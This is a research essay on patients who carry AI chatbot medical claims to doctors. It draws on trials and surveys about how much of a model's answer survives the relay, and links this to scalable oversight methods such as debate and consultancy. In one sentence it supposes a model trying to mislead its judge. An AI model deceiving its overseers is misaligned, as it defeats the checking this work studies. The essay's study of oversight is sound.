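# When non-experts carry AI claims to experts: evidence from patients and doctors, and what it means for scalable oversight

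## Who carries AI claims to experts, and why does it matter for oversight?

Many people now ask an AI chatbot a medical question before they see a doctor, then bring part of the answer to the appointment. Some do the same with legal questions before they see a lawyer or file papers with a court. The expert then has to catch the chatbot's mistakes, often without knowing that a chatbot was involved. For about 25 years, researchers have studied patients who bring information from the internet to their doctors. Their findings bear on the AI safety question of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge on their own.

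One eye patient's visit shows how much can change on the way to the expert. Ben K, in *Navigating clinical care when patients consult ChatGPT first*, passes on a story from an ophthalmologist. A patient complained of "a curtain cutting across their visual field", the classic description of a retinal detachment, an emergency in which the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye comes loose. The doctor examined the eye and diagnosed something benign. Only then did the patient explain. They had noticed brief and much milder disturbances, ChatGPT had suggested a detachment, and they were afraid the doctor would miss it unless they used the right words. (The story is second-hand and comes from a company blog for clinicians, so it illustrates the problem without showing how often it happens.)

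The story has four roles. ChatGPT is the model. The patient is the *lay intermediary*, a person without expertise in the matter who takes a model's claim to an expert. The ophthalmologist is the *checker*, who judges whether the claim is right. The patient is also the person affected, since their eyesight is at risk. In medicine one person usually fills both of the patient's roles, though sometimes a relative takes the claim to the doctor. *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* (吕, 林 and 陈, 2026), a Chinese news report on patients who bring AI diagnoses to the clinic, describes a family who looked up stomach-cancer surgery with an AI tool and then told the surgeon to remove at least 30 lymph nodes. Some research links more thorough removal to prognosis, but the right number depends on the stage of the tumour and on how many nodes the surgeon can find, which is few in some early cancers.

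That surgeon received a *relayed claim*, which is a model's claim as it reaches the expert through a lay intermediary. The intermediary may quote it, paraphrase it or, as here, turn it into a request. The request gave the number without the conditions under which it holds, and the surgeon could not tell from it whether the AI tool or the family had left them out. *Fidelity* is how much of what the checker needs survives in the relayed claim. It was close to zero in the eye case, because the ophthalmologist needed the real symptoms and the fact that a chatbot had raised a detachment, and at first got neither. The chatbot's suggestion had also changed the patient's account of their own symptoms, which is worse than an omission because the doctor had no reason to look for the change.

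The intermediary also shapes what the expert learns by choosing which claims to bring (*selection*) and whether to say that they came from an AI model (*disclosure*). The eye patient disclosed the source only after the examination. In St Emlyn's *Your Patient Already Asked ChatGPT*, the emergency doctor Stevan Bruijns writes that some patients mention the chatbot openly, some at the very end of the consultation and some never. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* (Kim, Parkhouse and Leung, 2026) analysed 291 Reddit posts about personal health use of AI. Some posters hid the source, or brought it up indirectly, because they expected clinicians to dismiss anything from a chatbot. Because people choose what to post on Reddit, these accounts show that concealment happens and give a motive for it, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

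### Three routes from a model to an expert

On the direct route, the checker has *direct access*, meaning they see the model's full output and can question the model. A doctor who types a case into a chatbot has direct access. Bruijns considers how a doctor could get it during a consultation. A man with chest pain came in convinced he was having a heart attack because ChatGPT had told him so. His heart trace showed nothing diagnostic, and a blood test for heart muscle damage was negative. Bruijns suggests that a doctor could ask such a patient to type those results into the chat and see whether the answer changes, but calls this the riskier option because the new answer might reassure the patient or raise new worries.

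The relayed route covers every claim that passes through a lay intermediary, and fidelity varies enormously. The eye patient's "curtain" is near the low end. Near the high end, a Reddit user in the study by Kim and colleagues sent their care team an AI-written message listing tests that ChatGPT and Gemini had suggested, and the team ordered them. The wording arrived intact, but the claim was still relayed, because such a message doesn't show the user's prompts or let the clinicians question either model.

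On the third route, no expert sees the output, or one sees it only after the user has acted. Rossillo, in *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*, reports a case from the kidney specialist Heedeok Han. His patient had symptoms of low sodium and gave ChatGPT a list of her medications. ChatGPT recommended stopping one of them, and she did so before telling Han. By her next visit her sodium had stabilised. 吕 and colleagues describe a case with a worse outcome. A man in his thirties who felt tired, had lost his appetite and had dark urine entered his symptoms into an AI tool and bought medicine based on its answer. When he reached an emergency department two weeks later, his liver enzymes were more than ten times the normal limit, and he needed hospital treatment.

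We know about both of these people because they eventually saw a doctor. Clinics have no record of someone who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers, or gets worse without seeing a doctor. Some cases become known through lawsuits instead. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, mentions a Florida man who is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

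The route matters beyond the clinic because of *scalable oversight*, the name for methods that aim to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Few people can check a long computer program or a treatment plan outside their own field. If developers train a model on the approval of people who cannot tell good work from bad, they may end up rewarding work that merely looks good. In debate, one scalable oversight method, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, where one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In most of these methods the judge sees what the models wrote, so the accuracy that researchers measure applies only to claims that reach the judge directly. If a large share of the claims that people act on reach a competent judge second-hand, or not at all, many mistakes would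 get through even if that accuracy were excellent.

AI companies already encourage users to take medical questions to their doctors. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes, and the company encourages people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Scientific American, for *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI to decode their medical*, that Claude's proper use is to help people prepare for conversations with their doctors. In both cases, the doctor is supposed to catch the model's errors before they cause harm, but relies on the user to bring the information needed to do so. Timothy Crimmins, a cardiovascular physician at Columbia, told Rossillo that doctors do not know which AI tools their patients use, so they have no way to judge how valid the information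 is.

### How common the practice is

The most reliable figures for the United States come from KFF (2026), a nonprofit health-policy organisation, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. About a third (32%) had used an AI tool for health information or advice in the past year, and 19% had used one to explain a medical test, a lab result or a diagnosis. Some did so because they saw their results before talking to a doctor, which 28% of those who had used AI for health gave as a major reason. Scientific American explains that a federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, gives patients immediate online access to their results, so they can read a scan report days before a doctor discusses it. The practice went well for Judith Miller, a 77-year-old in Wisconsin, who asked Claude to explain an imaging result, took its possible interpretations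 to her follow-up appointment and felt better able to share in the decisions.

The same poll roughly indicates how many users take the relayed route and how many act alone. Of the adults who had used AI for physical health (29% of the population), 58% later saw a doctor or other provider. So about 17% of all adults consulted a chatbot about their physical health and then saw a professional within a year. At most that many relayed the chatbot's answer, since some will have kept it to themselves. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, 36% had used AI for physical health, and more than half of those users (21% of the age group) did not see a doctor afterwards. Many of their questions may have been too trivial for an appointment, and KFF did not ask what the chatbot had advised.

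A second poll by KFF (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% used AI tools for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Of these monthly users, 69% were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, compared with 51% of people who rarely or never used one. This confidence probably affects which users take AI claims to doctors, because people who trust their own judgement have less reason to ask.

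OpenAI's own count is far larger. In July 2026 the company said that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the figure at one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, and in mid-June OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still put it at 230 million. A gain of 70 million in five weeks looks more like the result of an out-of-date June figure, or a change in the counting, than a change in people's habits. The count comes from the company that sells the product, and it includes people who ask about insurance or exercise and people who never see a doctor.

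Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* has the most direct numbers on what happens in the consulting room. Wolters Kluwer publishes clinical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The polling firm Ipsos ran the survey for it from 11 to 14 March 2026 and, according to Wolters Kluwer, recruited 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients across the United States online. Of the patients, 42% said they frequently or very frequently brought AI-generated information to appointments, while 60% of the clinicians said patients did so that often.

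EMARKETER's *More patients are bringing genAI health advice to the doctor’s office* gives the 42% as a share of people who had seen a doctor or nurse in the past year and already used AI for healthcare, not of all patients. This rate doesn't contradict the clinicians' rate, because one is a share of patients and the other a share of clinicians. A doctor who sees twenty people a day will encounter the practice daily even if only one in ten of them does it. The questions also seem to have differed. Patients reported how often they brought AI-generated information, while clinicians reported how often patients arrived having researched their health with AI, which patients can do without mentioning it.

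Patients and clinicians also disagree about how clinicians respond. Patients reported that 19% of clinicians acknowledged the information but discussed it no further, while only 10% of clinicians described their own response in similar terms. Clinicians may overstate how much they engage, or patients may mistake a short answer for a dismissal. The patient sample is small, so the gap could also be partly noise.

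How often doctors meet patients who have used AI varies with the patients they see. 吕 and colleagues cite a Fudan University survey in which about 70% of doctors had met outpatients who used AI to look up health information (the more exact percentages in the report all fit a sample of 75). Yet two Beijing hospital doctors, one of whom treats mostly older people, told the same reporters that they rarely saw patients arrive with AI results. None of these figures measures how many of a chatbot's claims a patient passes on, or how many of its wrong claims, and those numbers matter most for oversight.

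### Why medicine, and where the comparison breaks down

Medicine has the richest evidence on non-experts relaying claims to experts, partly because patients were bringing doctors claims from the web before chatbots existed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) summarises the research on patients who searched the web before a visit. Searching sometimes improved their understanding and encouraged them to take part in the consultation. It also showed them severe and unlikely conditions and made them more anxious, and they often still treated the doctor as the main authority. In medicine, an examination, a lab value or a later diagnosis can show who was right, which is seldom so clear when a client brings a chatbot's argument to a lawyer. Medical researchers also run randomised trials, including an Oxford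 study of 1,298 people who used chatbots to work through medical scenarios.

Much of the newer work is weaker than that. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China and surveyed another 546, and found that those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported a better understanding of their doctor's diagnosis. But they used a convenience sample, measured everything at one time, and did not require the chatbot session and the doctor's visit to concern the same illness, so their study cannot trace a claim from the model to the doctor.

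Even perfect medical evidence would apply only partly to AI oversight. The largest difference is that a doctor can often test the claim without the model's help. The heart trace and the blood test counted against a heart attack whatever ChatGPT had written, and the ophthalmologist could examine the eye. Scalable oversight is for cases where the checker has no such test and must rely largely on what the models produce. Low fidelity should therefore do more damage there than in a clinic, where the doctor can examine the patient directly. Oversight researchers must also allow for a model that is trying to mislead its judge, which is not usually a worry with health chatbots.

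Patients are also unusual intermediaries. They have first-hand evidence, such as where it hurts and when it began, and a good history can make up for a garbled account of what the chatbot wrote. An office worker who takes a model's tax analysis to an accountant may have no such evidence to add. But patients have a lot at stake, and the eye patient exaggerated out of fear. Someone with less to lose might distort less, so in this respect medicine could make relaying claims through non-experts look worse than it is elsewhere.

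The checker's verdict is also less binding in a clinic, because a patient can still follow the model's advice after the doctor says it is wrong. *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that patients of Jason Goldman, a Florida internist, have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication.

Finally, the ophthalmologist's job was to find out what was wrong with the eye, not to audit an AI system. If the patient had never mentioned ChatGPT, the ophthalmologist could still have done that job fully and sent the patient home safe, but only the patient would have known that the model had raised a false alarm. An expert can make the right decision without providing any oversight of the model, so a study that measures only the decision doesn't show whether anyone caught the model's error.

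## How much of a model's answer survives the trip through a lay user?

The fullest measurement comes from the Oxford trial mentioned above, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine falling ill at home and to work out what was wrong and where to get help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They had to agree on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

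The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups could talk for as long as they liked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants then chose a course of action and wrote down the medical conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition in the answer key. Most people worked through two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 answers.

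When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants described the scenarios instead, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers contained one. For GPT-4o, the losses at the two stages were of similar size:

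| Stage | Relevant condition present | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the scenario itself | 94.7% | |
| GPT-4o talks to a participant | 65.7% | 29.0 points (31% of what was there) |
| Participant writes a final answer | under 34.5% | more than 31.2 points (over 47%) |

So participants' final answers retained at most 36% of GPT-4o's unaided performance. The second loss is probably larger than the table shows, because participants could name a relevant condition from general knowledge and get credit for it even if GPT-4o had never mentioned it.

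### What the user tells the model

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to see what was going wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which point towards gallstones. The scenarios also contained many irrelevant details, so participants had to guess what to pass on, as real patients do.

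A single detail can matter a great deal. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one of them said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, which is fair, since both accounts were alarming. But a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

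Users also steer the model by how they phrase their questions. Some participants relied on closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Prompts can also include other people's opinions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) covers 960 responses from OpenAI's consumer health tool to cases written by clinicians, including versions in which the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that this shifted the tool's advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is a large effect.

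People steered search engines in a similar way before chatbots existed. Kwakernaak, Eekhof and colleagues (2019), in *Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, gave 155 Dutch adults the signs of one of four harmless conditions and had them record what they typed into Google. Of those who saw a picture of a seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign skin growth, 61% judged it severe before they searched, and this fear influenced what people typed. Most looked up a disease they already suspected, such as melanoma, instead of describing what they saw. Only 20% of the group reached the right diagnosis, but the picture may have been harder than the other cases, because search strategy made no significant difference to accuracy once the researchers controlled for the scenario.

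### Whether the model asks for the rest

A doctor makes up for a partial account by asking questions. Hua and colleagues tested whether chatbots do the same, using models from July 2026 chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and mentions only in later messages that they take insulin for diabetes and have skipped a dose. That combination suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 9 of 12 runs (four cases on three models), the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply.

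The exception was the case that opened with chest pain, where all three models began with warnings and questions. This suggests they can behave more like a doctor when the first message sounds alarming. A short instruction to ask before advising also removed the early self-care advice, but even then only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. This small demonstration ran each model only once per case, so the counts are not failure rates. They show that models released well after the Oxford trial can still start from a patient's mistaken framing.

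Asking more questions also helps with real patients. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offered 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before listing possible diagnoses. These four were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version, judged against diagnoses that participants had received from a clinician. It made little difference whether they followed the standard questions taught in medical school or chose their own. So developers can recover part of the first loss by changing how the chatbot runs the conversation.

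### What the user takes from the answer

When a model suggested a correct condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

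If real patients choose among a model's suggestions as these participants did, a doctor can learn almost nothing about whether a suggestion is right from the patient's decision to mention it. The doctor might still assume that the patient has ruled out the silly suggestions and kept the sensible one. The patient may also mention only one of the two or three conditions the model offered, and leave out the right one.

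Some transcripts suggest how people chose. Two participants seem to have treated the model like a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One withheld a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it back to the right answer. So lay users can catch errors, but the overall figures suggest that few did.

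The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that 47% of the control group named one, which together with that ratio implies about 33.5% for the chatbot users combined. The controls were also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Only 43% of answers across all groups were right on this, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

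The trial doesn't show why the controls did better. Perhaps a page that names a disease and lists its symptoms is easier to compare with a scenario than a chat that mentions several diseases in passing. The chatbot users did not seem to notice a problem. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

An ordinary web search doesn't add much either. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021), 5,000 US adults read a description of a health problem in fewer than 50 words and gave the three diagnoses they thought most likely. They then searched the internet, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again. The share who listed the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Judgements of urgency did not improve (74.5% correct before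 and 74.1% after).

In Levine and Mehrotra's study, 85.1% of respondents kept their original diagnosis after searching, 9.6% went from wrong to right, and 5.4% went from right to wrong. That means about a fifth of the people who started out wrong corrected their diagnosis, while about one in nine of those who started out right switched to a wrong one. No comparison group spent 12 minutes rethinking without searching, so the search may not explain the whole gain. Kwakernaak and colleagues found a much larger improvement, from 11% correct to 44%, probably because few of their participants could name the conditions at first. Search seems to help most when people start with no firm idea.

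These percentages can't be compared directly with the Oxford ones because the cases and scoring differed. But Levine and Mehrotra's before-and-after design shows how participants' views changed, which the Oxford trial couldn't do because it didn't record what participants thought before they used the chatbot. Lay users usually start with a view of their own and mostly keep it after seeing new information. When a patient reports what "the AI" said, part of the report may be the patient's own first guess, which the chatbot did not contradict clearly enough.

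In the randomised trial *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues tested how well laypeople decided where to seek care before and after using a program. People given a language model made the right decision 54.8% of the time before using it and 54.2% afterwards. For people given a good symptom-assessment app, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. People will evidently change their minds on a program's advice, so stubbornness can't fully explain the chatbot result. Symptom-assessment apps usually ask a set of questions and end with one clear recommendation, which leaves the user less to sort out. That may account for the difference, and it would fit what Breda and colleagues found about interviews.

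Having a model play the patient could be a cheaper way to study this, and Bean and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of their final answers, far above the human rate, and the scenarios in which they did well did not match those in which people did well. An oversight experiment that used a model as the lay intermediary would probably make relaying claims through a lay user look much safer than it is.

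### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

The Oxford participants were not ill, and illness could change the result in either direction. Someone in real pain can describe it first-hand and has a strong reason to read the answer carefully, but may be too frightened or tired to do so. Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026) object in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* that studies of this kind make people commit to one answer after a single conversation, whereas real patients live with their symptoms over time. The participants also wrote their answers in a form. A doctor could have asked what else the chatbot had said, and might have recovered some of what the form missed. But a patient in a short appointment might say less than these participants wrote.

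The trial finished collecting data in October 2024, and the models it tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now far behind the best systems. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, because these models already named them in nearly every case when they were given the scenario directly. In the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, said that the models have the knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. To close that gap, a newer model would have to draw out more of the facts from users or give its answer in a form they retain.

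Urgency is different, since the models in the Oxford trial chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time even without a user. Newer models had plenty of room to improve, but the evidence from early 2026 is disappointing. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* adds that in 42% of cases, GPT-5 was sometimes right and sometimes wrong when given identical input. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

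None of this shows whether users now take more away from the answer. The tests of ChatGPT models and of ChatGPT Health used written cases with no human user, and Hua and colleagues scripted or simulated their patients. Breda and colleagues had thousands of real users, but they scored the chatbot's diagnosis, not the user's understanding of it. Their chatbot also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. So the first loss has probably shrunk where developers have built in a proper interview, but the size of the second loss with current models is unknown. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025, addresses the question more directly by comparing laypeople who use a language model with laypeople who use an ordinary search engine.

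### What the user tells the doctor, and whether they name the source

A user who has understood the answer may still not mention it to a doctor. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Blease and colleagues surveyed 115 people who had a rare disease or a child with one. Of these, 63 had used AI for the disease. Only 23 respondents said they had discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, so at most 37% of the users had done so. The paper reports that 78.3% of all respondents had not discussed it, but that figure overstates how often patients held information back, because it includes the 52 people who had never used AI for the disease.

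In the same survey, 37 people said that AI had influenced their medical decisions at least somewhat. So few respondents had discussed AI-generated information with a clinician that at least 12 of these 37 must never have done so. The respondents came from patient organisations and three quarters had a degree, so the proportions may not hold for other patients. Such engaged people may be more willing than most to raise things with a doctor, which would make the result more worrying, but the survey can't confirm this.

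Many of these users checked the models' answers by asking for sources or putting the same question to a second AI tool. Blease and colleagues point out that such checking can stay within a closed loop of online information and never involve a clinician. Several respondents had caught serious mistakes. One reported that a model reading a genetic report had confused two types of mutation, frameshift and nonsense. Most patients could not have spotted that error, so they would have had no reason to withhold the claim or warn a doctor that it might be wrong.

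Older figures for web searches look more encouraging. Kwakernaak and colleagues found that 65% of their participants had discussed something they found online with a doctor. The question was about past experience, although the paper's abstract reads as if participants had shared what they found during the experiment. Three quarters of those who had told a doctor got a positive response, and only 5% got a negative one. Most of those who had not told a doctor had forgotten or had no particular reason, and only three people worried that the doctor would no longer look at them with an open mind.

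The 65% and 37% figures come from surveys too different to show whether patients hide AI more than they hid Google. The first covers years of web use for any complaint among members of a Dutch consumer panel, and the second covers use of a new technology for one disease per family in a mostly American sample. Patients' reasons for silence are more informative. The Reddit users described earlier hid their source because they expected doctors to dismiss it. But people rarely post about forgetting to mention something, so forgetting may well be the more common reason, and a doctor can deal with it by asking.

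Neither survey separates which AI claims people raise with an expert from whether they say the claims came from AI. A mother might ask a specialist about a drug trial without saying that ChatGPT found it. She could then truthfully report that she had not discussed AI-generated information, even though the claim had reached an expert. The specialist would also have no reason to ask what she typed or what else the model said. Neither survey recorded whether the claims people raised were more accurate than those they kept back. The closest evidence is the Oxford finding that participants' choices had little to do with correctness. But that finding concerns what people believed, and a patient might raise a suggestion because they doubt it and want it checked.

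### When the model changes the patient's own account

A model can also change the evidence a doctor would use to check its claim, as happened with the eye patient who borrowed the phrase about a curtain. Doctors depend heavily on what patients tell them. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. Breda and colleagues cite that study and two later ones for an estimate that 75% to 80% of diagnoses are based on history-taking.

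A patient's history is useful because it is independent of any theory about what is wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of patients with a detached retina describe a curtain over their vision, and that 4% of eye patients without one do too. Hearing the word "curtain" then multiplies the odds of a detachment by 20. If chatbots lead another 16% of the patients without a detachment to use the word, 20% of them now say it, and hearing it multiplies the odds by only 4. A doctor who doesn't know about the chatbots will still multiply the odds by 20, which is five times too much. The model's guess in effect counts twice, first as a suggestion to the patient and then as a symptom that seems to confirm it.

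The evidence that patients use models to find words for their symptoms is stronger than the evidence that those words mislead doctors. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks through diaries and interviews, and found that helping patients communicate with their clinicians was one of the main roles language models played. Hua and colleagues found that adding one short instruction increased the number of runs that produced a summary for the patient to read to a clinician from 0 of 12 to 10 of 12. They recorded only whether a summary was present, and neither study set out to compare a patient's first description with what a doctor eventually heard.

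Chatbots may influence a patient's wording more than web pages did. Ding and Wang note that online health information is often fragmented and inconsistent, while a chatbot gives one coherent explanation built around the details the user typed in. The patient may find it easier to repeat that explanation, already phrased in medical language, than to describe their original, vaguer impressions.

Wording borrowed from a chatbot can also improve a patient's history. A chatbot's question might prompt a patient to mention that their headache came on suddenly, a fact they might otherwise have left out. The eye patient, by contrast, reported a symptom they had never had. Both patients would describe their symptoms in textbook terms, and the doctor could tell them apart only by learning what each had noticed before consulting the chatbot.

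## What does a relayed claim cost the expert in time and trust?

A doctor who wants to know what a patient noticed before asking a chatbot has to use part of the appointment to find out. The most careful survey of the burden that patients' own research puts on doctors is *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (2003). Murray, Lo and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 2,000 randomly chosen US physicians in the winter of 2000–01, and 1,050 completed it. Of these, 85% had met a patient who brought internet information to a visit, although 59% said that fewer than a fifth of their patients had done so.

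A random half of the doctors also described the last such visit, which kept them from picking the most memorable one. The survey's best-known results come from these answers, about 400 per question. Of these doctors, 38% said the information made the visit less time-efficient, and 16% said it made the visit more efficient. They reported that the relationship with the patient improved in 38% of cases and worsened in 8%. Most saw no effect on the quality of care, while 25% saw an improvement and 5% saw a decline.

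As far as the doctors could tell, 90% of these patients wanted an opinion on what they had found. Some also wanted a change of medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral (13%). Doctors did what the patient wanted completely in 23% of cases and partly in 59%, but these figures include requests for an opinion, which is easy to give. When patients wanted a test, a referral or a change of medication, only 9% got everything they wanted, 69% got part of it and 22% got none.

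The averages conceal large differences between visits:

| The visit, as the doctor described it | Less time-efficient | Relationship worse |
|---|---|---|
| Did everything the patient wanted | 27% | 0% |
| Did part of it | 36% | 6% |
| Did none of it | 59% | 27% |
| Did not think the request inappropriate | 28% | 1% |
| Thought the request inappropriate | 61% | 25% |
| Thought the information accurate | 31% | 5% |
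| Thought the information inaccurate | 58% | 19% |
| Did not feel challenged | 32% | 3% |
| Felt challenged | 71% | 35% |

Doctors reported losing more time and trust when they disagreed with the patient. This is awkward for anyone who relies on experts to catch mistakes, because doctors who went along with a request reported losing less time and goodwill than those who refused. Some doctors seem to have taken the easier course. Of the 128 who thought the request inappropriate for the patient's health, 4% went along with it completely and 59% partly. Murray and colleagues suggest that these doctors feared harming the relationship or losing time, but the published results include no question about their reasons. Some of the partial agreement could also have been sensible compromise, such as a simple blood test in place of a scan.

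### When the doctor feels challenged

About one doctor in six (17%) felt that the patient was challenging their authority, which was the survey's strongest predictor of a worse relationship. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the visit, these doctors had 14.9 times the odds of reporting that the relationship had worsened (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 40.5). The estimate is imprecise because only about 30 doctors reported a worse relationship. An inappropriate request from the patient was the next strongest predictor, at 9.9 times the odds. The accuracy of the online information did not independently predict a worse relationship.

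In 2002, Ahmad, Hudak and colleagues held six focus groups with 48 family doctors in Toronto, reported in *Are Physicians Ready for Patients With Internet-Based Health Information?* (2006). The doctors were happy for patients to read up on a diagnosis they already had, but had much more trouble with patients who arrived with their own diagnosis or seemed to be testing whether the doctor was up to date. These patients put them on the spot and made them defend their conclusions. Some doctors also took the patient's research as a sign of distrust.

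Part of the 14.9 probably arises because the same doctor rated both the challenge and the relationship from memory, and a doctor who felt insulted was unlikely to report that the relationship had improved. If the relationship was already poor, the doctor could also have taken an innocent question as an attack. *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients* (Lu and Schulz, 2024), a review of 22 studies of doctors' views, quotes a doctor in a Dutch survey who saw no problem with internet use when the relationship was good, and who had the most difficulty with new patients who arrived assertive or suspicious. The review also found that about 20% of doctors felt challenged in each of three surveys, from South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so the reaction is not limited to one country.

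Murray and colleagues' survey can't show who was right. Nobody independently checked the web pages or the requests, so "inaccurate" means only that the doctor disagreed, perhaps wrongly. The researchers didn't measure consultation times and had no data on patients' health, and they acknowledge that the patients might have described the same visits differently.

A doctor who is irritated by a patient's findings can still check them. Patients notice the friction, but many still think that raising their findings is worth it. *Consulting “Dr. Google”* (Arruda, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 200 patients at a large São Paulo hospital in 2019. Asked whether their doctor reacted with satisfaction to information from the internet, 32% disagreed and 16% agreed. Yet 39% agreed that they got a better explanation of their illness when they brought such information, and 16% disagreed. The rest were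 neutral or gave no answer.

### Working with the claim or shutting it out

The Toronto doctors had found their own ways to cope. Some recommended better websites or booked a second appointment, and one asked patients to leave their material for a couple of weeks to allow time to think about it. Others sent the patient to a specialist, wanted to charge for the extra time or spoke of "firing" belligerent patients. One said that a $15 visit did not pay for 15 minutes of going through printouts. The doctors were volunteers from a recruitment firm's list and were modestly paid, so the focus groups show the range of responses but not how common each one is.

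Lu and Schulz divide doctors' responses to information patients find online into two strategies. A participative doctor examines the information with the patient, explains the diagnosis and admits the limits of their own knowledge. A defensive doctor declines to discuss it, or dismisses the internet as a source. Many doctors use both strategies. In one reviewed study, 17 Swiss doctors described becoming defensive when patients seemed unable to judge health information, did not respect the doctor's expertise or would not consider the doctor's advice. The doctors judged a patient's ability partly by the education of the patient or a family member.

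The doctor's impression of the patient is a poor way to decide which claims deserve scrutiny, because a claim can be correct or dangerous regardless of how polite or educated the patient is. The impression is still some evidence, since someone who gives the doctor a muddled account probably gave the chatbot one too.

Most of this evidence comes from doctors' descriptions of themselves. Only one of the 22 studies used recordings. In its 21 recorded consultations, oncologists involved patients by encouraging them to use the internet, correcting what they had found and admitting when they themselves did not know something. Doctors may behave better when they are being recorded.

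A defensive response saves time at the appointment, but it also discourages patients from mentioning what they have found. One of the Toronto doctors said that most patients knew their printouts were annoying and so did not bring them. According to the survey study *Seeking But Not Discussing Online Health Information With Physicians* (2026), earlier research found that patients kept online findings to themselves when they saw a doctor as unreceptive or threatened. A doctor who responds defensively may therefore report few relayed claims and little lost time, while the patients go on using the same sources.

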